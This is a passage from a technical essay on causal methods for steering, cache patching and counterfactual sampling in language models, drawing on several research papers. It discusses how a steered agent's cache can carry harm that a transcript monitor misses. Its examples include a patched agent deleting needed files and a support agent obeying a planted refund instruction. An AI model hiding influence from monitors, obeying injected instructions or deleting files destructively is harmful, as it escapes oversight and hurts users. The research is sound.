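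In the second design, the model describes both zones without steering. The researchers then run this fixed text through it again at each dose, steering only at the tokens in one zone's turns. Every cache therefore comes from the same unsteered text. Over 160 sessions, the margin again rose steadily with the dose.

The paper prints one of these sessions in full as an illustration. The margin was 1.78 nats without steering, because the unsteered model happened to describe that zone as the cosier of the two, and 3.53 nats at full positive dose. Counting only the two labels, the probability of choosing the zone rose from about 86 to 97 per cent. The model named the same zone in both cases, so the steered cache strengthened an existing preference without changing the decision. The effect varied between sessions and models.

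#### Controls and exceptions

Adding any large vector to a model might disturb its choices, so Berg and Kaiser repeated the experiments with random directions of the same length, eight in the first design and 24 in the second. In OLMo-2-32B, the random directions had much smaller effects, centred near zero. They also built vectors for three unrelated contrasts (indoor and outdoor, large and small, fast and slow) by the same general method as the valence vector. In the five models with a clear valence effect, the unrelated vectors moved the choice less than valence did. Some moved it the same way whichever direction the researchers steered, as if the model avoided steered zones in general.

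The other six models were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-24B and three Qwen models (Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-32B). The pattern held in four of them with fixed text, and in three with text written under steering. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B showed no robust hidden-state effect, but neither is a clean negative result. When the researchers also asked which zone the model would rather avoid, and combined the two answers, valence had a larger effect than any of the 24 random directions in all seven models. In Qwen3-32B, this effect came entirely from the "avoid" question. Gemma-3-27B tended to disfavor the steered zone regardless of the direction of steering, and its effect shrank at the highest doses.

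Several further tests help to show what the altered cache does:

- Rebuilding the cache with steering of the opposite sign could reverse the preference, even though the words still favoured the other choice. For these models and doses, the hidden state could therefore outweigh the text.
- The effect didn't need any description. Berg and Kaiser replaced the model's replies with empty ones, leaving only the sentence that named the zone, and the effect remained positive in all seven models. It exceeded that of every random direction in all but Gemma-3-27B.
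- Most models could still repeat an earlier passage about as accurately after steering as before, so the steering had probably not worked by garbling their record of the text.
- In Llama-3.1-8B most of the effect came from the altered keys, in Qwen3-14B it came from the values, and in OLMo-2-32B both contributed. An experimenter who restored only the values would therefore remove most of the hidden-state channel in one model and little of it in another.

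Both channels also depend on training. Berg and Kaiser ran the same steered transcripts through four successive versions of OLMo-2-32B. Both channels were small in the version trained only to predict text, and they grew mainly during direct preference optimisation, a stage that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The valence directions were almost identical in all four versions, so training changed how the model used that information. A hidden-state effect measured in one version of a model may therefore differ in the next.

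Weak steering can also produce the effect. At full dose, the steering vector was 30 per cent as long as a typical residual stream vector in OLMo-2-32B, and up to 70 per cent as long in other models. In the three models where Berg and Kaiser tried weaker doses, they still detected an effect at one thirty-second of full strength, where the vector was 1 to 2 per cent of the typical length.

The bigger reason for caution is that the choice between Zone K7 and Zone M2 is arbitrary, so even a small influence can change it. The 1.75 nats in the printed session would raise the probability of an action from 50 to 85 per cent, but from 1 per cent to only 5.5 per cent. If an agent has strong reasons not to delete a file, a real hidden-state effect might therefore rarely change what it does.

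### Why the two designs measure different things

Berg and Kaiser treat their two designs as estimates of the same hidden-state channel, and the results were close. When they ran both in a single experiment, the estimates differed detectably in three of the seven models, by 11 to 16 per cent of the effect. But the designs don't have to agree, because the first measures what the altered cache adds to text that a steered model wrote, while the second uses text that an unsteered model wrote.

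In the risky-word example these are 0.31 and 0.16. The difference is an interaction between the two channels, because the altered cache does more harm when the risky word is present, and the patched agent writes that word more often. The company needs the first figure to know how much harm its monitor would miss in the patched agent's transcripts. The second is the effect of steering the agent while it reads a plan that an unsteered agent wrote.

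Whether the two designs agree also depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose the altered cache multiplied the odds of harm by 2.25 whether or not the risky word was present. Harm would rise from 0.1 to 0.2 without the word and from 0.5 to 0.69 with it. In nats, the two designs would agree exactly. In harm rates, the hidden-state channel would be 0.16 on patched text and 0.12 on unpatched text. Berg and Kaiser report close agreement in nats, so the designs could still differ on how often a model takes an action.

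### How long a trace lasts, and whether the model can use it

The zone experiments used twelve descriptions of up to 70 tokens each, so some steered passages came hundreds of tokens before the choice, while others could be much closer. Berg and Kaiser also cite April 2026 work by Scott Sauers and colleagues, who found that brief steering can leave emotion-related traces in a model's activations that are detectable hundreds of tokens later. A trace is weaker evidence than a changed choice, because a model's activations can contain information that never affects its output. If the steered model was free to write different words, those words could themselves sustain the trace.

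In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can report on an earlier change to its cache. They steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B towards a concept, such as bread or death, while it processed a fixed opening exchange. Then they removed the steering, asked the model whether it detected an injected thought, and measured the probability that it would answer "yes".

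With a plain question, steering raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. The researchers then added a document to the opening message explaining how a model could in principle access its earlier internal states. With the document, steering raised the probability from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent. Filler text of the same length had only a minor effect with this version of the question, so the increase wasn't simply due to having more steered tokens.

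Random noise of the same size caused almost no shift towards "yes". Concept steering also caused almost none when the question had an obvious answer, such as whether water contains hydrogen. But for questions the model tends to get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, steering shifted the answer by up to 26 percentage points. Part of the effect could therefore be a general influence on uncertain answers.

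A second test is harder to explain that way. The model had to identify the concept by its number in a freshly shuffled list of nine, so a tendency to output the concept's name would not have helped. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read the answer from layer 62 of 64, in the prompting condition where the test worked best. The model identified "programming" 99.9 per cent of the time and "death" 89 per cent, but never "cats" or "bread". The signal was much stronger at these late layers than in the final output, because the last two or three layers weakened it.

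Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, object that such results show only that the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. The objection matters much less here than it does for claims about introspection, because an effect that persists in the cache when the text is identical travels through a hidden-state channel whether or not the model recognises it.

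Finding no hidden-state effect with one prompt does not show that the cache is harmless with others. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, almost the same steering had a negligible or a large effect depending on the surrounding text. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document instead reduced detection accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent.

### Cases where the words do most of the work

Other experiments suggest that the effect travels through the text. Chen and colleagues patched the model's internal judgment while the written verdict stayed fixed at "BLOCK", and the model's action preference barely changed.

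One possible reason this differs from the zone experiments is that Chen and colleagues patched a single position, whereas Berg and Kaiser steered whole turns. Another is that the two decisions may draw on different parts of the context. To choose between two zones, a model has to attend to the earlier passages about them, whose cache entries the steering altered. An agent that has already written "BLOCK" can read its verdict from that one word and may not need to attend to the patched position before it. If this is right, the effect through the hidden-state channel should be larger whenever the text doesn't state the information the later decision needs. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

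The self-corrections in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* also depend largely on the text. The researchers took answers in which the steered Llama-3.3-70B had gone off topic and then corrected itself, gave the first 500 to 2,000 characters to the same model without steering, and let it continue. The unsteered model corrected itself in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, while the steered model did so in 2 to 3 per cent of matched cases. About 95 per cent of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about 50 per cent under steering.

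Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a correction. The steering itself seems to interfere with correction, but the experiment can't show how, because one condition has both a steered cache and active steering, while the other has neither. A third condition that kept the steered cache but turned the steering off would separate the lasting effect of the cache from the effect of continuing to steer at each new token.

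### Experiments that would settle the question

The same ambiguity affects most work on steering, because steering usually stays on throughout the answer. An effect can come from the words already written, the altered cache, or the steering applied at the current step. Stopping the steering early removes the third source but does not separate the first two. Researchers did this in the Prefix Steering experiments and left the question open.

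For ordinary steering vectors, such as those for refusal or flattery, an experiment could combine both of Berg and Kaiser's designs with free generation. The model would write the first part of an answer once with steering and once without. Researchers would then run each text through the model with and without steering to produce four caches, and let the model finish the answer from each cache with steering off. If the effect persists only through the text, the two caches for each text should lead to the same outcomes on average. Repeating the experiment with random directions would show whether any difference is specific to the vector, and inserting neutral passages of different lengths before the decision would show how quickly the difference fades.

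For agents, the decision should be a real tool call. In the file-server case, the researchers would let the patched agent write its plan, stop it just before its first deletion command, and save the files, transcript and cache. They would then run it from that point many times with the original cache and many times with a rebuilt one, restoring the files each time. If the harm rates in the table held and the one risky word were the only relevant change in the text, the agent would do harm in 69 per cent of rollouts with the original cache and 38 per cent with the rebuilt one. A hundred rollouts in each group would be enough to detect that gap, but a gap of five percentage points would need roughly 1,600 in each.

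If the gap were large, the company could also use the rebuilt cache as a safeguard. Reprocessing the transcript without the patch before every deletion would remove whatever the patch had left in the cache, but would require one more pass over the text each time. The remaining effect, an increase in harm from 18 to 38 per cent, would come from words that the monitor can read.

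## Should the sampling noise be redrawn or kept?

Suppose the company has the full record of one run in which the patched file-server agent wrote "purge" and then deleted files that people needed. An engineer wants to know whether the agent would have done the same without the patch, so they remove the patch and rerun the agent from position t. The sampler can draw the new tokens using either fresh random numbers or the ones from the original run. Reusing the original numbers is an old technique in computer simulation called common random numbers.

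The difference is easiest to see with the risky word alone. Say the sampler draws a number u between 0 and 1, and the agent writes the word if u is below the word's probability, which is 0.2 without the patch and 0.7 with it. If both runs share one u, the word appears in both when u is below 0.2 and only in the patched run when u is between 0.2 and 0.7. If each run gets its own u, the two choices are independent. Out of 100 pairs of runs, we would expect:

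| Risky word appears in | Shared draw | Fresh draws |
|---|---|---|
| Both runs | 20 | 14 |
| Only the patched run | 50 | 56 |
| Only the unpatched run | 0 | 6 |
| Neither run | 30 | 24 |

A patch has the same total effect whether the researcher redraws the noise or keeps it, because an average difference is the difference between two averages, and sharing the noise doesn't change either average. In both columns, the patch adds 50 risky words per hundred runs (50 − 0 and 56 − 6).

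The answer to the engineer's question does change. Of the 70 patched runs that contain the risky word, 20 would have contained it without the patch if the draw is shared, and 14 if it is fresh. The patch therefore caused the word to appear in 71 per cent of those runs with a shared draw, and in 80 per cent with a fresh one.

### Precision

Sharing the noise can also make an average more precise. The variance of the difference within a pair is

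Var[Y(1) − Y(0)] = Var[Y(1)] + Var[Y(0)] − 2 Cov[Y(1), Y(0)].

For a given prompt, fresh draws make the covariance between the two runs' outcomes zero. Shared draws usually make it positive, because draws that raise or lower the outcome in one run tend to do the same in the other.

Keeping the noise helps only a little for the patch in the risky-word example, which raises the probability of harm from 0.18 to 0.69. With 100 pairs, the standard error falls from 0.060 to 0.050 at best, when every run that ends in harm without the patch also does so with it. But for a patch that raises the probability from 0.18 to 0.19, redrawing the noise could require about 30 times as many rollouts for the same precision.

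*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) uses shared noise to compare different models. Shared noise reduced the number of samples needed on benchmarks, but it sometimes changed the models' ranking when a judge compared their answers in pairs. The ranking can change even though the averages stay the same, because a win rate depends on which answers are paired. In the table above, the patched run is riskier in 50 of 100 pairs with a shared draw and in 56 with fresh draws.

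### An irrelevant step that looks decisive

The choice of noise has caused the most trouble in attempts to find out which step of an agent's run led to a failure. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. To test a step, Shah keeps everything before it, draws the step again from the same model and lets the agent continue many times. (This changes the agent's actions and not its activations.)

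Suppose we rerun the agent from the look-up to test that step. Even if the new look-up is just like the old one, the agent also decides about the refund again, and in some reruns it decides against it. Bad outcomes become rarer, so the look-up seems to have mattered. Shah identifies this confound and handles it with a rule for choosing among the steps. Common random numbers would be another solution, but Shah considers them hard to use once the two runs have different contexts.

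Mahale took up that alternative. For step k of a run with outcome y, he defines two total effects:

TE_fresh(k) = E[Y | step k redrawn, later noise redrawn] − y

TE_CRN(k) = E[Y | step k redrawn, later noise kept] − y.

He compares them on the full version of the simulated agent he used to check pinned continuations. It has four steps: the retrieval is the second, the step that usually copies it (a tool call) is the fourth, and the first and third affect nothing. The tool call has its own noise u, and it copies the retrieved value if u is below 0.9 and reverses it otherwise. As before, the retrieval is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the outcome is the average of the retrieval and the tool call, and both were 1 in the original run, where u was 0.77. The last column gives the direct effect for comparison:

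| Step redrawn | Total effect, fresh noise | Total effect, original noise | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step (irrelevant) | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Third step (irrelevant) | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh noise, the irrelevant first step gets exactly the same effect as the retrieval, and Mahale proves that this happens on every run of the chain. Restarting at either step draws a new retrieval and a new tool call, so the outcome averages 0.5 and both effects are 0.5 − y, whatever y was. The third step likewise gets the same effect as the tool call, because restarting at either one keeps the retrieval and redraws the tool call. No cut-off on effect size could therefore separate the irrelevant steps from the relevant ones. The reasoning also applies outside this chain, since redrawing a step that influences nothing,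 with fresh noise afterwards, is the same as starting from the next step.

With the original noise, redrawing an irrelevant step leaves every later step as it was, so its effect is exactly zero.

### When the decisive step gets zero too

An effect of zero doesn't prove that a step is irrelevant. Suppose the tool call's noise had been 0.95, so that it reversed the retrieved value. If we keep that noise and redraw the retrieval, a 1 leads to a tool call of 0 and a 0 leads to a tool call of 1. The outcome is 0.5 either way, so the retrieval's effect is exactly zero, although its direct effect on such a run is 0.25 in size. This should happen in one run out of ten, and Mahale found it in 9.7 per cent of 20,000 simulated runs. Redrawing the noise also gives an effect of zero, because the original outcome and the average after a restart are both 0.5.

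For that run, zero is the right answer, since no value of the retrieval would have changed the outcome. It would be wrong to conclude from this that the retrieval has no influence. The exact cancellation also requires the retrieval and the tool call to count equally towards the outcome. Mahale tried six weightings, and only equal weights gave exact zeros. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the effect on these runs would be 0.1 in size, still much smaller than the 0.5 on the other runs.

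Redrawing also gives an estimated effect of zero for any step where the agent has no real alternative. If the tool call always copied the retrieved value, every redraw would return the same action, and the call's estimated effect would be zero even though the call makes up half the outcome. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how often the redraw changed the action. This problem affects patching less because a patch changes the probabilities instead of drawing from them again.

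If we averaged over many original runs, every total effect in the table would be zero. This is because redrawing a step from an unchanged agent and continuing produces another ordinary run, whether the noise is redrawn or kept. The two columns therefore differ only for individual runs.

We can also remove the confound without keeping any noise, by comparing the reruns with a second set of reruns that start just after the original step, instead of with the single original outcome. *Thought Anchors* used a comparison of this kind when it resampled sentences of a model's reasoning. On Mahale's chain, this comparison gives 0 for the first step, −0.45 for the retrieval, 0 for the third step and −0.05 for the tool call. It also gives −0.45 on the runs where the tool call reversed a retrieved 1, because it averages over what the tool call might have done. But it doesn't show what would have happened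 in one run with that run's own noise. For that, the researcher has to keep the noise, and for a language model must first decide what the noise is.

### The Gumbel-max construction

One number was enough to decide between two words, but a language model chooses among perhaps 100,000 tokens, and there are many ways to turn random numbers into a token with the right probabilities. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, use one called the Gumbel-max trick. For every token i in the vocabulary, the sampler draws a separate noise value gᵢ from the Gumbel distribution, for which

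P(g ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x)).

It then adds each noise value gᵢ to that token's logit ℓᵢ and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. To find the token that a patched model would have written with the same noise, we add the same noise values to the patched logits and again pick the token with the highest total.

Often nobody saved the noise, and only the text is left. The text still reveals something, because at each position the token that appeared must have had the highest total. Ravfogel and colleagues use this to draw noise values that could have produced the text. At each position, they

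1. draw the winning total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log Σ exp(ℓᵢ),
2. draw every other token's total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by its own logit and cut off at the winning total, and
3. subtract the logits from the totals, which leaves the noise.

They then run the changed model with this noise, drawing fresh noise for the remainder if the new text is longer than the original. Many sets of noise values could have produced the same text, so repeating the procedure gives a range of counterfactual texts. In the engineer's case, if "purge" and "archive" are the only two words available, the procedure would start from the patched run with "purge" and produce "archive" for the unpatched agent 71 per cent of the time, as in the shared-draw column above.

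*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) avoids the inference by saving the state of the random number generator at every token. Reusing the seed would not be enough, because a rerun that starts halfway through a reply would begin with the random numbers used for the first token.

Their experiments changed the text and not the activations, but they illustrate the effect of keeping the noise. Llama 3 8B wrote a short story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island and loses everything for its gold. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and let the model rewrite the rest. With fresh noise, the new story diverged from the original after a few words. With the original noise, it stayed identical for another sentence and a half, and then Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back. Under that run's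 noise, changing the name therefore altered the ending. From the fresh-noise version alone, we could not have told whether the name or the new draws were responsible. Across 4,000 outputs from each of two models, with one token replaced in each output, texts regenerated with the original noise were closer to the original than those regenerated with fresh noise.

### Side effects of interventions

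Ravfogel and colleagues used their method to test how cleanly common interventions work. Two steered activations, one towards honesty and one towards describing women instead of men. A third, MEMIT, edits a model's weights to change a single fact, such as the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome. A fourth was ordinary instruction tuning, which also changes the weights.

For each intervention, the original model continued 500 sentence openings from Wikipedia by up to 25 tokens. The researchers then inferred the sampling noise behind each continuation and reused it to generate a continuation from the changed model. Few of these sentences have anything to do with the Louvre, honesty or gender, so an intervention that affected only its target would have left nearly all of them unchanged. MEMIT came closest, changing about 10 to 15 per cent of the text by edit distance (the share of the text that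 must be changed to turn one version into the other). The other interventions changed more. For example, steering Llama 3 8B towards honesty turned an announcement of a musicians' union event in New York into one in Wisconsin.

They also tried 75 sentences that did place the Louvre in Paris. After the edit, 54.6 per cent of the new versions put the museum in Rome and 45.4 per cent still put it in Paris. Other details often changed too. In one sentence, the museum's founding date moved from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became a pope.

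The same model with the same noise would reproduce the original text exactly, so the intervention must have caused every difference. But the edit distance doesn't reliably show how much the intervention changed the model. If the changed model chose the same token as the original 98 per cent of the time, 40 per cent of 25-token continuations would still differ. After the first difference, the model is continuing a different sentence, so a small change in one early probability can produce a large edit distance. The method shows that the side effects are real. The change in next-token probabilities on the original text, which is a direct effect, would show how large they are before they accumulate.

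*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) infers the noise behind a student's essay, then replays it with a prompt that asks for a better essay, so that the result resembles the student's own work. The noise is multiplied by a factor β, and higher values give closer resemblance. This is useful for teaching, but with any β other than 1, the model no longer samples from its own probabilities, so averages over such texts would not give the total effect. The averages would also be wrong if the starting text came from a person, because the inferred noise would not be typical of the model's own runs.

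### Same probabilities, different counterfactuals

The probabilities alone don't determine what would have happened in a given run. A different sampler could write the risky word when u is below 0.7 if the agent is patched, and when u is above 0.8 if it isn't. The probabilities would still be 0.7 and 0.2, but no value of u would produce the word in both runs. The patch would then be responsible for the risky word in all 70 of the patched runs that contain it, instead of 50. Patched and unpatched rollouts can't show which sampler gives the right answer, however many are run, because both samplers produce the same frequencies.

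This sampler is contrived, and Ravfogel and colleagues argue for the Gumbel construction partly because it rules out such cases. The Gumbel construction satisfies counterfactual stability, which means a different token can replace the original only if the intervention multiplied that token's probability by a larger factor than the original's. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, tokens A and B have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. If the model wrote A, and an intervention then raises A to 0.7 and lowers B to 0.3, the model must write A again.

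With only two possible tokens, stability is enough to determine the counterfactuals, and the patch is responsible in 71 per cent of the runs with the risky word. With three or more, other constructions also satisfy stability and can give different counterfactuals. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore add an assumption from Louis Thurstone's work on the psychology of choice, that each option has a fixed score plus independent noise from the same distribution, and the option with the highest total is chosen. Under this assumption, only Gumbel noise reproduces the softmax probabilities. They acknowledge that this is an appeal to precedent, and nothing inside a language model makes the assumption true. Chatzi and colleagues cite Martin Haugh and Raghav Singal, who argue that stability itself must be justified for each application and can allow some of the counterfactuals it was meant to exclude.

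The engineer's software has an actual sampler, whose rule determines what it would have drawn. But the company could replace that rule without changing any probabilities, and the answer to whether the patch caused the deletion in this run might change. Such a causal claim is therefore partly a claim about the sampler. An engineer who makes such a claim should name the noise model, and could check whether a second reasonable model gives the same answer.

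### How often two runs agree

For averages, there is no need to find the true counterfactual, and any coupling will do if each run keeps the right probabilities. Couplings differ in how often they give both runs the same token, and therefore in how much precision they can add. The limit depends on the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities p and q, which is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other:

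TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

No coupling can make the two tokens agree more often than 1 − TV.

Maximal coupling reaches this limit. For each token, it takes the smaller of the two runs' probabilities, and these minimums sum to 1 − TV. With probability 1 − TV, it draws one token in proportion to the minimums and gives it to both runs. Otherwise, it subtracts the minimums from each run's probabilities and draws that run's token in proportion to what is left.

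Inverse-transform sampling lays the tokens' probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draws one u, and gives each run the token whose segment contains it. This can make the runs agree less often than shared Gumbel noise would, because a change in one token's probability moves the segments of all the tokens after it. Mahale at first assumed the method was just as good, but found with his own validation script that it wasn't. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 in one run and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 in the other. B is equally likely in both runs, but its segment is 0.2 to 0.6 in the first and 0.4 to 0.8 in the second, an overlap of only 0.2. A and C also overlap by 0.2 each, so the runs choose the same token with probability 0.6, compared with 0.73 for shared Gumbel noise and 0.8 for maximal coupling.

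Mahale compared the two methods on artificial probabilities over 32 tokens. At a distance of 0.18, maximal coupling produced matching tokens 82 per cent of the time and inverse-transform sampling 41 per cent. Agreement under maximal coupling is always 1 minus the distance, but he warns that the figure for inverse-transform sampling does not generalise. At the same distance, it ranged from 63 per cent down to 0.4 per cent across vocabularies of 32 to 100,000 tokens and different spreads of probability. He did not test a language model, whose probabilities are often concentrated on a few tokens, so agreement in practice could be anywhere in that range.

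Maximal coupling needs the probabilities from both runs to draw each token, so the researcher must either save the full set of probabilities from the original run or recompute it, which takes one more forward pass per token. It also works on only one pair of runs at a time, whereas a researcher can reuse one set of Gumbel noise for any number of patches.

Even maximal coupling, the best available, does not keep long paired texts identical. If a patch moves 2 per cent of the probability at each token, half of the pairs have diverged by token 35, and only 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, are still identical after 100 tokens. If it moves 18 per cent, only 14 per cent of pairs are still identical after ten tokens.

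Shared noise reduces variance much less once two runs have diverged. The same noise values then apply to different sentences, and if one run has used an extra word, they also apply to different positions in the sentence. The variance reduction is therefore greatest for outcomes soon after the patch and probably small for those thousands of tokens later. For agents, Mahale recommends a method that partly solves this problem, which is to compute each random number from the identity of the run and the step number instead of taking the next one from a running generator. A longer plan then doesn't change the noise at the agent's next tool call, and if the two runs face similar choices there, they may well make the same one.

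### The limit set by hardware

All of this assumes that a model gives the same logits each time it is run on the same text, and on most servers it doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, September 2025) reports a test in which Qwen3-235B was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, where decoding is greedy and there is no sampling noise. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

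The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the processor adds numbers, so one user's result depends on how busy the server is. When He replaced the relevant routines with versions that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. Another common explanation is that the parallel parts of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order, but He rules this out, since the same batch of requests gives the same result every time.

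The fix makes the model slower. In a test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions, about 62 per cent longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a later version that reduces the slowdown to 34 per cent. Even then, a replay is only exact on the same hardware and software. Yuan, Li and colleagues found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that the number and version of the processors can also change a model's responses, particularly in models that reason at length. For small experiments, it is easier to use a local model with a fixed seed, which Shah observes replays exactly when it handles one request at a time.

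Rounding matters little for an average over many fresh draws, because ordinary sampling noise is far larger, but it can change the conclusion about a single run. If the engineer removes the patch, keeps the noise and gets a different text, the cause could be the patch or a change in rounding because the server was busier. Mahale's remedy is to replay the original run several times with nothing changed, measure how much the results differ, and report only effects at least that large.

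The comparison between original and rebuilt caches needs the same check. The original cache was built one token at a time, while a rebuilt one usually comes from processing the whole transcript at once. According to He, standard attention routines can add numbers in a different order in the two cases, so the caches can differ slightly even if nobody steered the model.

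## Do the direct and indirect parts add up to the total?

In the risky-word example, the direct and indirect parts don't add up to the total. Changing only the word raises the harm rate by 0.20, and changing only the cache raises it by 0.16. These sum to 0.36, but the whole patch raises the rate by 0.51. The remaining 0.15 is the interaction, which appears only when the word and the cache change together.

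We can calculate it from the harm rates in the four conditions, where the word, the cache, both or neither come from the patched run:

0.69 − 0.38 − 0.34 + 0.18 = 0.15.

This is the difference between the cache's effect when the patched model generates the word (0.31) and its effect when the unpatched model does (0.16). The altered cache raises the probability of harm by 0.4 if the risky word is present and by 0.1 if it is absent. The patch makes the word appear in 50 more of every 100 rollouts, so the difference is 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.15.

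The interaction is a product of two changes, so it shrinks faster than either of them as the patch gets weaker. For a very weak patch, the direct and indirect parts nearly add up to the total. Suppose a patch of half the strength raised the word's probability by 0.25 and had half the effect through the cache. The text alone would add 0.10, the cache alone 0.08 and the interaction 0.0375, so the interaction's share of the total would fall from 29 to 17 per cent.

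At the other extreme, the interaction can be the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates certain proteins in the body and then attacks the disease jointly with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins can affect the disease alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the drug works.

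### How the order of the sum decides the split

A researcher who wants two numbers that add up to the total can change one channel first and then the other. The result depends on the order:

| Order of changes | Through the text | Through the cache | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word first, then cache | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Cache first, then word | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.51 |

The text carries 39 per cent of the effect in one row and 69 per cent in the other. The model gives no reason to prefer either row, since the patch changes the word's probability and the cache in the same pass. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* that choosing between such splits means assigning the interaction to the direct or the indirect effect, and that the choice is often somewhat arbitrary. It is also easy to choose by accident, because subtracting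 the natural direct effect of 0.16 from the total and crediting the remainder to the text gives the second row.

The alternative is to keep the interaction separate. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out a version with four parts, due to the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. With "risky word absent" as the reference case, it splits the patch's effect into

0.51 = 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.15 + 0.20.

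The 0.10 is the harm that the altered cache adds when the word is absent. The 0.06 is the extra harm it does in rollouts that would have contained the word anyway (0.2 × 0.3), and the 0.15 is the extra harm it does in rollouts where the patch added the word. The 0.20 is the effect of the added words with an unaltered cache. If we take "risky word present" as the reference, the first two parts become 0.40 and −0.24, but the 0.15 and the 0.20 stay the same.

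### Interaction in activation patching

The same term affects ordinary activation patching, where the model makes a single forward pass. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compare two common ways of testing a component M, such as an attention head. Both use a clean prompt a and a corrupted prompt a′. In denoising, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt but gives M its activation from the clean one. In noising, they run the clean prompt but give M its activation from the corrupted one. The two effects are

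denoising: Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

noising: Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)).

Denoising and noising both measure a component's effect, but the rest of the model processes the corrupted prompt in denoising and the clean prompt in noising. Subtracting the denoising effect from the noising effect gives the same combination of four outcomes as above, with the rest of the model in place of the cache. Applied to the word in our example, denoising would give 0.20 and noising 0.35.

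Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the difference in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should end with the name that has appeared only once. Their corrupted prompts used the same templates with new names and no repetition. Over 1,000 pairs of prompts, they tested all 144 attention heads. The table gives four of them, with effects in logits and ranks in brackets:

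| Head | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9, copies the right name | 2.575 (1st) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12th) |
| L9H6, copies the right name | 1.085 (2nd) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142nd) |
| L5H5, helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 (19th) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2nd) |
| L8H6, steers the copying heads away from the repeated name | −0.021 (133rd) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1st) |

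The most important head by one method ranks 133rd by the other, and L9H6 changes from helpful to harmful. These differences make sense given what the heads do. L8H6 is useful only if other heads act on its output, so restoring it alone doesn't help, but removing it from a working model does a lot of damage. L9H9 can produce the right name largely by itself, but removing it from a working model does little damage.

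Groups of heads interact too. Earlier researchers had identified 26 heads as the circuit for this task. Replacing those 26 with their corrupted activations lowered the model's preference for the right name by 4.75 logits, but replacing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the preference by 1.44 logits when the circuit is intact but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is corrupted, so replacing them as well reverses part of the drop.

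Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove that the interaction is zero if the output responds linearly between the two prompts, and that its upper limit grows with the distance between the clean and corrupted activations. Using more similar prompts can therefore reduce it. When the corrupted prompt only swapped tokens symmetrically, the interaction nearly vanished and the two rankings almost agreed, but L5H5 and the three similar heads dropped out of the top 26 because they contribute almost entirely through interaction. They think it is better to report the interaction as a finding than to try to remove it. In this they follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who make the same case to medical researchers in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*.

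These figures come from a small, old model doing one task in one pass, so they don't measure how strongly words and cache interact over a rollout. The closest evidence is the gap between Berg and Kaiser's two cache designs, which was 11 to 16 per cent of the effect in three models and undetectable in four. That gap is far smaller than the interactions in GPT-2, but it was measured in nats, on a choice between two meaningless zones.

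### When the parts oppose each other

The direct and indirect effects can also have opposite signs, which statisticians call inconsistent mediation. Mahale suggests that in an agent, a retrieved document might directly support approving a request but also cause a later check to raise a flag.

He works through such a case with his simulated agent by reversing one sign. The retrieval a₁ now adds to the outcome, with weight 0.2, and the tool call a₃ that usually copies it subtracts, with weight 0.8:

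y = 0.2a₁ − 0.8a₃.

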